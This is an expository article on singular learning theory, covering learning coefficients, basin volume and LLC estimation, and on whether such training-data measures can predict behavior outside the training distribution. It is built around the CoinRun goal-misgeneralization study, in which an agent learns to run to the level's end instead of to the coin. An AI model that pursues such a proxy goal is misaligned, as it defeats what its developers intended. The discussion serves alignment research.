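# Can complexity measured on training data predict behavior outside the training distribution?

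## Learning coefficients, basin volume and the question they leave open

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts them until the function does well on examples from some source, called the training distribution. Usually a vast number of different parameter settings would do equally well, and the learning coefficient and the basin volume are two measures of how large this set of settings is. Both are calculated from the loss on the training distribution, which is a score for how badly the network does there. Yet some researchers propose using them to predict which goal or algorithm a network will follow on inputs unlike any in its training.

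An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows why such a predictor would be useful. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a numerical reward) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

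The agent picked up a fair number of coins, but the raw score is misleading because the coin is often in the agent's path anyway. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with this kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

"Get the coin", "go to the end" and "go to the wall" all fitted training equally well. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it to the right every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different stand-ins for the coin, one guiding the agent's actions and the other reflected in the critic's estimates.

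Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ran past the coin far less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the original result and adds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. In the original setup, though, levels with the coin away from its usual place lay outside the support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, so more levels from that distribution could not have distinguished the two goals. Langosco and colleagues attributed which goal the agent learned to the inductive biases of the network and the training method, and they expected that agents would often learn a proxy goal because it uses simpler features.

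That guess does not include a numerical measure of simplicity. Singular learning theory (SLT) provides a candidate. It is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function.

### Counting the settings that fit

Let $w$ stand for the $d$ parameters of a network and $q$ for the training distribution over inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. The network gives $y$ the probability $p(y|x,w)$, and its average loss is

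$$L(w) = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\log p(y|x,w).$$

If $w_0$ is a setting with the lowest possible average loss, then the average excess loss of any other setting, as Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, writes it, is

$$K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0).$$

$K$ is zero at every setting that does as well as the best. Now choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters with $K(w)$ below $\varepsilon$. (Strictly, the volume carries a weight, the prior distribution over parameters, but a prior that is positive near the best settings does not alter the exponent that follows.) Watanabe proved that as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the volume follows the law

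$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity, and $c$ is a positive constant. A smaller $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so more settings remain nearly optimal.

Four losses, each with two parameters, illustrate what the symbols mean. Each parameter runs from −1 to 1, so the parameter space has area 4. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the first and last losses as examples. The areas follow from elementary integration.

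| $K(w)$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Area at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| $w_1^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon) + 4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | $8\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 |

The first loss is an ordinary bowl with one lowest point. In the second, $w_2$ makes no difference, so it is a flat direction, meaning the training loss does not change along it. The third has its minimum along a cross. From the center, moving along either axis leaves the loss unchanged, but moving along both at once raises it. Watanabe's proof uses a change of coordinates that turns $K$ into a product of even powers. Each coordinate then gives a candidate exponent. The smallest candidate is $\lambda$, and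 the multiplicity $m$ is the number of coordinates that tie for it. In $w_1^2 w_2^2$ both coordinates give 1/2, so $m = 2$, which produces the logarithm.

The exponent of the volume gives a sensible answer even where the simpler method of counting the directions in which the loss curves upward fails. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial whose title uses the geometers' name for the learning coefficient (real log canonical threshold), explains why. At the center of the cross, every second derivative is zero, so the count would be zero too, as if the parameters had no effect.

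A model is regular if each parameter setting gives a different function and the loss curves upward in every direction at its only minimum. Near this minimum, $K$ is approximately $\tfrac12 (w-w_0)^{\top} H (w-w_0)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The settings with $K$ below $\varepsilon$ fill an ellipsoid. Each of its $d$ axes has a length proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and its volume is a constant times $\varepsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$. Hence $m = 1$ and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2$, half the parameter count, whatever the data. The curvature affects only the constant $c$.

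Neural networks are not regular. In a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise), doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. This sort of degeneracy, where many nearby settings have the same loss, makes $\lambda$ less than $d/2$. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the simplest case. If a model has ten parameters but its loss is a sum of only eight squares, changing the parameters in two directions doesn't affect the loss, and the coefficient is 8/2 rather than the 10/2 of a regular model. $2\lambda$ can therefore be read as an effective number of parameters, though it can be a fraction.

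The quantities above describe a whole parameter space, but a trained network is a single point in it. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume to a small ball around one minimum $w^*$ and define the local learning coefficient (LLC), $\lambda(w^*)$, as the exponent there. One would compare the LLC of a network that heads for the coin with that of a network that heads for the end. A lower LLC means the solution is simpler for that architecture to implement. Lau and colleagues state explicitly that the LLC does not measure the complexity of the task itself.

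### Exponent and volume

Basin volume is a cruder measure. It is the volume of the region around the solution where the excess loss stays below a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) converts this volume into the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would land in the region. The paper also uses a stricter variant that limits how far the network's outputs may differ from those of the trained network, instead of limiting the loss. It applies this variant to Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a limit of 0.01 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

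Basin volume depends on the constant $c$ and a finite threshold $\varepsilon$, which the learning coefficient leaves out, so the two measures can rank solutions in opposite orders. Suppose solution A has volume $\varepsilon^{10}$ and solution B has volume $10^6\,\varepsilon^{11}$. A has the lower exponent, but at a threshold of 0.001, B's basin is a thousand times larger. The volumes are equal at a threshold of one millionth, and A's is larger only below that. Treating a basin volume as a learning coefficient, or the reverse, therefore assumes that the threshold is already below any such crossing.

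The volume and the exponent each have a drawback. The volume depends on the units of the parameters, because a smooth change of coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others. Lau and colleagues prove that such a change can only multiply $V(\varepsilon)$ by a factor between two positive constants, so the exponent stays the same even though the volume changes. But the exponent is defined in the limit of infinitely small excess loss, which no real network reaches, and what happens at a finite tolerance is presumably what matters in practice.

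Much of the interest in basin volume comes from the volume hypothesis, the proposal that solutions that generalize well occupy far more of parameter space than solutions that don't, and that training finds them mainly for this reason. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states the hypothesis in terms of test loss, proposing that gradient descent reaches a given test loss about as often as random parameters that fit the training data would. The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how training and test accuracy are jointly distributed over the parameters of networks with binary weights, and found that gradient learning generalized better than random sampling, by a margin that generally shrank as the training set grew. In this literature, "generalize" means accuracy on held-out test data, which is an easier test than the moved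 coin.

### From volume to odds

What connects these volumes to learning is Bayes' rule. It starts from the prior and, after $n$ training samples, gives a new distribution over parameters, the posterior. The posterior mass of a region $U$ around a minimum $w^*$ is proportional to

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the samples and $\varphi$ is the prior. For a rough calculation, replace $L_n$ by its long-run average $L$ and take out the factor $e^{-nL(w^*)}$. What remains under the integral is $e^{-nK(w)}$, with $K$ now measured from $w^*$. That is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where $K$ is well above it. So the integral roughly measures the volume of parameters with excess loss under $1/n$, which is $V(1/n)$, or about $c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The negative logarithm of $Z_n(U)$ is the free energy of the region:

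$$F_n(U) = n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

Watanabe proved this expansion, including for random samples. The first term penalizes a region for poor fit, and the second penalizes it for complexity. The constant $c$ is absorbed into the $O(1)$ term.

Now take two regions A and B. Their posterior odds are $e^{F_B - F_A}$, and the leading terms give

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx e^{\,n(L_B - L_A)}\; n^{\,\lambda_B - \lambda_A},$$

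where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses at the two minima. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, state the same result in logarithms. With equal losses the first factor is 1 and the odds are about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. If the coefficients differ by 1 and there are a million samples, the region with the lower coefficient is favored by nearly a million to one. A difference of one half still gives a thousand to one. Whole networks can have coefficients in the hundreds or more, so gaps of several units would not be surprising, and the odds then become astronomical.

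That calculation depends heavily on the two solutions having equal loss. At a million samples, $\log n$ is about 13.8, so a loss advantage of 0.000014 nats per sample cancels a full unit of $\lambda$. The odds also leave out the constants. If the two values of $c$ differed by a factor of a thousand, the odds would be a thousand to one or a billion to one, depending on which solution has the larger $c$, instead of the million to one that the formula gives.

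If the losses do differ, more data eventually favors the lower loss. Suppose B has a loss 0.001 nats lower than A and a coefficient 10 higher. Setting $0.001\,n$ equal to $10 \log n$ puts the crossing at about 117,000 samples, where most of the posterior moves from A to B. Watanabe describes such jumps as phase transitions. If two goals agree on the whole support, their losses are equal on every possible training set, so there is no crossing, and more data from the same source only increases the odds in favor of the goal with the lower coefficient. This is why the learning coefficient looks promising for cases like CoinRun.

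### What the theorem assumes

CoinRun itself is outside the theorem. The samples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a reinforcement learner changes the levels and positions it meets as its behavior changes. One can get closer with a supervised version: record a player's button presses on the training levels and train a network to predict them. A player who wants the coin and a player who wants the end of the level could press the same buttons on all of these levels, so the two goals tie exactly in loss. (Successive frames of a game are still not independent, though one could sample them sparsely.)

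The loss must also be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. ReLU units have a corner at zero, so a network of them does not obviously qualify. *DSLT 1* expects the results to extend to such cases, but the theorems do not yet cover them. The theorems also require a condition on the variance of the loss, part of which is that all the best settings give the same distribution almost everywhere. Lau and colleagues note that this condition holds automatically when some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly, but that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data. In their setup the model is $p(y|x,w)\,q(x)$, which is zero wherever $q(x)$ is zero, so two settings can meet this condition and still make completely different predictions for inputs there.

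The expansion also holds only in the limit as the sample size $n$ goes to infinity, and Watanabe remarks that for a deep network even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity. Finally, it assumes a Bayesian learner, whereas real networks are trained by gradient descent, for which the corresponding claim remains a hypothesis.

### Measuring it near a trained network

Nobody can compute $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent by letting the trained parameters wander and recording how much the loss rises. Starting at $w^*$, they run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of training data with random noise at every step, and add a pull back towards $w^*$ so that the walk stays local. The estimate is

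$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\text{average of } L_n(w) \text{ along the walk} - L_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

For $m = 1$, a short calculation shows why the estimate works. If the walk visits parameters in proportion to $e^{-n\beta K}$ and the volume grows as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the excess loss along the walk has a density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda - 1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The mean of that density is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. With a million samples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average excess loss of 0.01 nats would mean a coefficient of about 720.

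The best check so far uses deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers and whose true coefficients are known from theory. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, recovered the true values in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but weaker evidence that it works for ordinary networks, whose true values are unknown. The method also loses its formal guarantee of unbiased sampling when it uses small batches. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) also notes the missing guarantees and adds that tuning the sampler can take a lot of computation when the answer is unknown. Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates between networks in a shared setting rather than trusting any single estimate.

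### Training inputs only

Used comparatively, the measure carries information about inputs the network was not trained on. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks learning addition modulo a prime. Such networks often memorize their training sums first and only much later begin to get the others right, a delayed jump called grokking. LLC estimates from the training data alone tracked the onset of that jump. In Bayesian learning, the expected loss on a fresh sample exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda/n$.

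But the fresh sample in the formula comes from $q$, and the held-out sums were split at random from the same table as the training sums. A CoinRun level with its coin halfway along has probability zero under the training distribution, so it adds nothing to $L$, and therefore nothing to $K$, $V(\varepsilon)$, the free energy or the average along the sampler's walk. A level that turned up once in a billion draws would add almost nothing. A network's off-distribution behavior is what it does on inputs like these, and "get the coin" and "go to the end" lead to different actions only on such inputs. Every quantity in this section is an average over training inputs, which leaves open whether any of these quantities can predict what the network does on other inputs.

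## The view that these measures cannot see off-distribution behavior

On one view, no complexity measure computed entirely from training inputs can predict behavior outside the training distribution, because its value does not depend on what the network does there. The mathematician Lionel Levine writes in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that a large network has astronomically many parameter settings that fit its training examples perfectly, and that "they disagree wildly everywhere else". If two settings that disagree have the same learning coefficient $\lambda$, knowing $\lambda$ does not help to tell them apart. The case for this view rests on a short proof about what $\lambda$ depends on and some examples small enough to work by hand.

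### Only the support matters

Suppose a network learns the same task from two different sources of inputs, with densities $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$. The sources differ in how often each input turns up, but the correct output for a given input is the same in both. Let $D(x,w)$ be the expected excess loss at the single input $x$, compared with giving the correct outputs their true probabilities. $D$ is never negative. If some setting of the network reproduces the correct outputs exactly, the average excess loss under each source is

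$$K_i(w) = \int q_i(x)\,D(x,w)\,dx.$$

Now suppose the ratio $q_1/q_2$ stays between two positive constants $r$ and $R$ on the support. Multiplying by $D$ and integrating gives

$$r\,K_2(w) \le K_1(w) \le R\,K_2(w).$$

Every setting with $K_1$ below $\varepsilon$ therefore has $K_2$ below $\varepsilon/r$, and every setting with $K_2$ below $\varepsilon/R$ has $K_1$ below $\varepsilon$. In terms of volumes,

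$$V_2(\varepsilon/R) \le V_1(\varepsilon) \le V_2(\varepsilon/r).$$

Rescaling $\varepsilon$ by a fixed factor only multiplies $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ by a constant, so both sources have the same $\lambda$. This step uses a basic property of the coefficient listed by Watanabe: if $K_1$ is at most a constant times $K_2$, then $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_2$.

So in a supervised version of CoinRun, making one kind of training level a thousand times more common would not change $\lambda$. Inputs outside the support add nothing to either integral, so under these conditions the only feature of the training distribution that affects $\lambda$ is its support.

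The proof needs both conditions. If no setting reproduces the correct outputs exactly, the best setting trades off errors on some inputs against errors on others, so changing the inputs' frequencies can change which setting is best, and with it the coefficient. If one density falls to zero at the edge of the support while the other does not, their ratio is not bounded between positive constants and the proof fails. But relaxing either condition only makes the frequencies of training inputs matter, and inputs outside the support still contribute nothing.

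### A parameter with no effect in training

The simplest example is a network with two parameters,

$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_3,$$

where $x_3 = 0$ in every training input. (The numbering leaves $x_2$ free for the next example.) Let the correct output be $x_1$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The excess loss is then half the mean squared error of the prediction:

$$K(a,b) = \tfrac12\, s\,(a-1)^2, \qquad s = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2].$$

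$K$ depends only on $a$, so $b$ is a flat direction and $\lambda = 1/2$ for every value of $b$, as with the loss $w_1^2$ earlier. Basin volume is also the same for every $b$, except near the ends of the parameter range. Measuring over a wider neighborhood would not distinguish values of $b$ either, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it (*Almost Bayesian*, 2025), and here they are all 1/2.

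For an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, the output is $1 + b$, which is 1 if $b = 0$, −1 if $b = -2$ and 101 if $b = 100$. The response to the new feature depends entirely on $b$. The training loss does not fix $b$, so its value in practice must come from something else.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a version of this argument with binary features. If $x_2 = 0$ throughout training, the rule "$x_1$" and the rule "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" (which flips the answer whenever $x_2$ is 1) give identical answers on the training data, but they always disagree when $x_2 = 1$. The paper illustrates this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. The data don't rule out a network that swaps cats and dogs when the pixel is yellow. Nobody expects this to happen, but Aaronson and colleagues use the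 example to show that the standard theorems on generalization can't explain even why it doesn't, because they assume that test inputs come from the training distribution.

They describe the two rules as "nearly equally easy" for a network to represent, so $\lambda$ could differ slightly between them, whereas in the linear example it is the same for both.

ReLU networks provide a nonlinear case. One example in Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, is a network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never negative. It has two hidden units, which compute

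$$\max(0,\;x_1 + x_2 - 2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\;-x_1 - x_2 - 1),$$

and its output is their sum. For nonnegative inputs the second unit is always at zero, and small changes to its weights keep it there. Aoyagi therefore deletes the unit, along with its weights, before calculating the coefficient. But at $x_1 = x_2 = -3$ the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 5. The full network outputs 5 there and the reduced one outputs 0. If the weight on the second unit's output were −100 instead of 1, the full network would give −500, again with the same $\lambda$. Off-distribution behavior can thus come entirely from a unit that contributes nothing to the coefficient.

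What about inputs that are merely very rare? Go back to the linear network and suppose that $x_3$ equals 1 once in a billion training inputs, independently of $x_1$, which averages zero. Then

$$K(a,b) = \tfrac12\, s\,(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10^{-9}\, b^2.$$

Both parameters now affect the loss, and the exact coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1, so a one-in-a-billion input counts as much as a common one in principle. In practice, it has almost no effect. If $b$ runs from −1 to 1, the second term never exceeds $5 \times 10^{-10}$, so it doesn't start to restrict the volume until the tolerance is below that, which corresponds to more than two billion samples. At a million samples, the sampling estimate described earlier would gain only about 0.00001 from $b$, while the exact coefficient gains 1/2.

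*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a reinforcement learning agent can come close to the highest possible expected reward in training and still have the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish that goal from the intended one are rare enough.

### Two features that always coincide

CoinRun has a different structure, because the agent does meet both features in training but never meets them apart. Let $x_1$ be the distance to the coin and $x_2$ the distance to the end of the level, and let a network compute how far to run:

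$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_2.$$

In training the two distances are equal, and the correct answer is that shared distance, again with noise of variance 1. The excess loss is

$$K(a,c) = \tfrac12\, s\,(a + c - 1)^2,$$

which is zero all along the line $a + c = 1$. To find the coefficient, use $u = a + c - 1$ and $v = a - c$ as coordinates. $K$ becomes $\tfrac12 s\,u^2$ and $v$ drops out, so $\lambda$, which a smooth change of coordinates leaves unchanged, is 1/2 at every point on the line.

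Now put the coin at distance 2 and the end of the level at distance 10.

| $a$ | $c$ | Distance the network says to run | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 (to the coin) | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 (to the end) | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 (halfway between them) | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 | −6 (backwards) | 1/2 |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a pair of goals that lead to the same behavior in training but not outside it. For such a pair, $\Delta\lambda$ is zero, so the posterior odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ do not grow. A million more training levels would leave the odds between the coin-seeking and end-seeking solutions at their prior value.

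One might suspect that the tie comes from the way this network handles both features alike. But suppose the distance to the end reaches the output through three weights in a row:

$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + c_1 c_2 c_3\,x_2, \qquad K = \tfrac12\, s\,(a + c_1c_2c_3 - 1)^2.$$

The coin-seeking solution has $a = 1$ and the other weights at zero. The end-seeking solution has $a = 0$ and needs all three other weights set to 1. At both solutions, changing $a$ alone changes the expression in brackets at a steady rate, so that expression can serve as a coordinate, as $u$ did, and the coefficient is 1/2.

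Basin volume does differ slightly between the two solutions. The bracketed expression changes faster near the end-seeking solution, where its gradient has length 2, than near the coin-seeking solution, where its gradient has length 1. The nearly optimal region is therefore half as thick around the end-seeking solution, which gives the coin-seeking solution a two-to-one advantage in volume, regardless of the amount of data.

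These toy networks are given the two distances as inputs, which is their main weakness as evidence about real networks. An agent playing CoinRun has to locate the coin from pixels, and recognizing a coin may take more machinery than running right until something blocks the way. The examples prove that solutions with different off-distribution behavior can have equal coefficients, but they don't show how often this happens in large networks.

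### The objection from analytic functions

In both linear examples, the training inputs lie on a line within a two-dimensional space. If $x_3$ instead varies independently of $x_1$ in training over any interval, however short, $K$ gains a term in $b^2$, and only $b = 0$ fits. This determines the network's response to $x_3$ for all values, including values far outside the interval.

By the identity theorem, a function that is analytic on a connected domain and zero throughout some open region (one that extends a little way in every direction from each of its points) is zero on the whole domain. Many networks with smooth units, such as tanh, have outputs that are analytic in the input, so the difference between two of them is analytic too. If two such networks agree exactly on an open region of training inputs, their difference is zero there, and they agree everywhere. Two goals that differ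 off-distribution then couldn't both fit the training data.

Aoyagi proves a version of this for the coefficient itself. Suppose the error of the network at input $x$ is a polynomial in $x$, with coefficients $h_i(w)$ that depend on the parameters. Up to a constant factor, the average squared error is

$$K(w) = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,h_i(w)\,h_j(w),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the average over training inputs of the product of the $i$th and $j$th powers or products of powers in the polynomial. A polynomial that isn't identically zero can't vanish throughout a region of positive volume, so the matrix $M$ is positive definite. $K$ therefore lies between two positive multiples of $\sum_i h_i(w)^2$, a sum that does not involve the training distribution at all. Training on a small patch of the input space gives the same $\lambda$ as training on a much larger region. Aoyagi adds that the result extends to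 analytic functions.

In this setting, the coefficient measured on training inputs also applies to the inputs the network receives later, so the measurement does carry information about off-distribution behavior, but the setting is rare.

A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of any given length. However the model represents them internally, they are isolated points with no open region around them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) compares the functions $x$ and $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$. Both are polynomials, and therefore analytic, and both return 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11, but at zero the first gives 0 and the second gives −352. (The paper uses remainders after division by 19, where −352 becomes 9.) If inputs and outputs can each take 19 values, $19^{16}$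 functions fit the three observations, divided evenly among the 19 possible answers at zero.

A theorem in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) shows that when the data can take finitely many values, each with positive probability, the coefficient depends on the set of parameters that give all these values their true probabilities. So for a network with discrete inputs, its predictions on inputs that never occur in training do not affect the coefficient.

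Inputs that vary continuously often lie on thin sets too. If the top-left pixel of every training photo is red, the photos all lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space of possible images, and that slice contains no open region. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where the goals are hard to tell apart because the coin's position equals the end position in every training level, though not in later levels. Any equation of this kind confines the training inputs to a thin set, so the identity theorem does not apply in the kind of case where one would want to use it.

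The theorem also doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their outputs are piecewise linear and so not analytic where the pieces meet. In Aoyagi's two-unit network, for example, the training inputs can fill the open quadrant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive. The networks with and without the second unit agree throughout that quadrant but differ at $(-3, -3)$.

Even when the functions are analytic and the region is open, the agreement has to be exact, and training produces only approximate agreement. The tenth Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1, but at $x = 2$ it equals 262,087. If a network's error is 0.001 times this polynomial and its training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the error on those inputs never exceeds 0.001, but at $x = 2$ it is 262. With noise of variance 1, the average excess loss on the training inputs is less than $5 \times 10^{-7}$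 nats, so the total would reach one nat only after more than two million samples. Aoyagi's theorem still holds for such functions, but the constants that relate $K$ to $\sum_i h_i^2$ may be very large or very small, and $\lambda$ does not depend on them because it describes only the limit of zero excess loss.

### What researchers concede

The theory's supporters largely accept the limitation. In 2023, readers discussed *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a blog post that presents SLT as an explanation of generalization, and one of them asked whether any theorem used the theory to quantify generalization out of distribution. An SLT researcher replied that existing work concerned generalization within the training distribution. The researcher called the theory's account of that essentially complete for Bayesian learning, and said that work on applications beyond it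 was under way but not yet public. (Another reply pointed to two earlier papers by Watanabe on covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct output for each input does not.)

Levine also introduces the learning coefficient to explain why networks predict well on new data from the same source. He leaves generalization to other data as an open problem, using the example of whether an agent learns to reach the coin or to move right.

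Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT*, written at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, traces the difficulty to the assumption that training data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If a network learns to classify animals from photos taken outdoors, he writes, it is very difficult to use theory that relies on this assumption to reason about whether the network will also classify them correctly indoors. When future inputs come from the same distribution, a small average error on that distribution is enough to bound the expected error on them. Without that assumption, one has to consider how closely the network matches the right answer on every input it might receive, and Bushnaq does this to derive his own bound.

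A solution that works on all inputs also works on the training inputs, but the reverse is generally false. Bushnaq therefore expects the ordinary learning coefficient to be smaller than a counterpart defined over all inputs. He lists the size of this gap in real networks as an open question.

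## The view that off-distribution behavior uses parameters and so shows in the learning coefficient

Two networks can give the same output on every training input and still compute it in different ways. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that such differences determine how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. They reason that patterns in the data shape the loss landscape (the loss as a surface over parameter space), that the landscape steers training, and that training builds the internal structure (algorithms and representations) that determines the outputs on new inputs. If they are right, the shape of the landscape around a trained network should carry information about its off-distribution behavior. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures one aspect of that shape.

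Some evidence supports the early links. Interpretability researchers have found recognizable algorithms inside networks, and small language models learn patterns in a regular order, from pairs of adjacent tokens to longer and more abstract patterns. The last link has less support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present it as their position rather than a result, and they acknowledge that the connection between internal structure and generalization still needs to be worked out mathematically.

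### A property of the neighborhood

This view is consistent with the proof that $\lambda$ depends only on the support. The loss at a parameter setting depends only on the network's training outputs at that setting, but the LLC also depends on the losses at nearby settings. If two networks have identical training outputs, a small change to their weights may still change the training outputs of one and not the other. The two networks then have different LLCs, even though every loss in the calculation comes from training inputs.

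A network with three weights is enough to show this:

$$f(x) = a\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + x_3),$$

where $x_3 = 0$ in every training input and the correct output is always 0, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero, each with mean square $s$. The excess loss is

$$K = \tfrac12\, s\,a^2\,(b_1^2 + b_2^2).$$

$K$ is zero when $a = 0$ or when $b_1 = b_2 = 0$. If $a = 0$, the network outputs zero on every input, including those where $x_3$ appears. Near such a setting, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ not both zero, $K$ behaves like a constant times $a^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. (It is also 1/2 where all three weights are zero.) If $b_1 = b_2 = 0$ and $a$ is nonzero, $K$ behaves nearby like a constant times $b_1^2 + b_2^2$, so the LLC is 1. This network also outputs zero in training, but it outputs $a\,x_3$ when $x_3$ appears.

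The coefficients differ by 1/2, so the posterior favors the silent solutions by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000 to one at a million samples. This formula omits constants that change the odds somewhat. If each weight has a uniform prior on $[-1, 1]$ and $s = 1$, direct integration gives odds of about 1,400 to one against $|a| > 1/2$ and about 160 to one against $|a| > 1/10$.

The LLC detects the response to $x_3$ here, though it could not in the network $f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, because $x_3$ now reaches the output through the same weight $a$ as $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the earlier network, $x_3$ had its own weight, and nothing in training depended on it. Here, if $a$ is nonzero, $b_1$ and $b_2$ must both stay at zero, because otherwise ordinary inputs would affect the output. Keeping the response to $x_3$ therefore constrains weights that affect the training loss, and the LLC reflects this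 constraint.

The cost also depends on how the network keeps quiet. In the example, silence with the switch on requires two weights to have exact values. Now replace the network with one that has a threshold,

$$f(x) = a\,\max(0,\; b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + x_3 - 1),$$

and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay between −1 and 1. Whenever $|b_1| + |b_2|$ is below 1, the expression in the maximum is negative on every training input, so the output is 0 for any value of $a$. Small changes to the weights don't disturb this. All three directions are flat and the LLC is 0, whether $a$ is 0, 1 or −1. For an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 2$, the output is $a$. The posterior's preference for silence has disappeared, even though $x_3$ still shares its outgoing weight with the other two inputs.

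The LLC can reveal off-distribution behavior in a large network only if that behavior shares weights with the computation used during training, and if keeping it inactive during training constrains some of those weights. This may well be common, since the components of a large network read from and write to the same internal vectors. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer no theorem showing this, and small changes in how components are connected can reverse the preference, so that the solutions that keep the behavior inactive are the more complex ones.

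Estimates of the learning coefficient can also differ from its exact value. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to about a thousand to 500 data points and estimated their LLCs. The estimates were below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and they fell further as the input range narrowed from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. The exact learning coefficient should not change with the range, because the identity theorem implies that two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. This contradicts Lakkapragada's explanation that different polynomial coefficients can give the same function on a restricted range.

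A likelier explanation is that the coefficients of high powers of $x$ barely affect the fit on a narrow range, though they can have an enormous effect outside it, as with the Chebyshev polynomial. (Above degree 499, there are also more coefficients than data points, so some directions in parameter space don't affect the fit to the sample at all.) The exact LLC counts all of these coefficients, but the estimate largely misses those that matter most outside the training range.

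### When the simpler solution fits slightly worse

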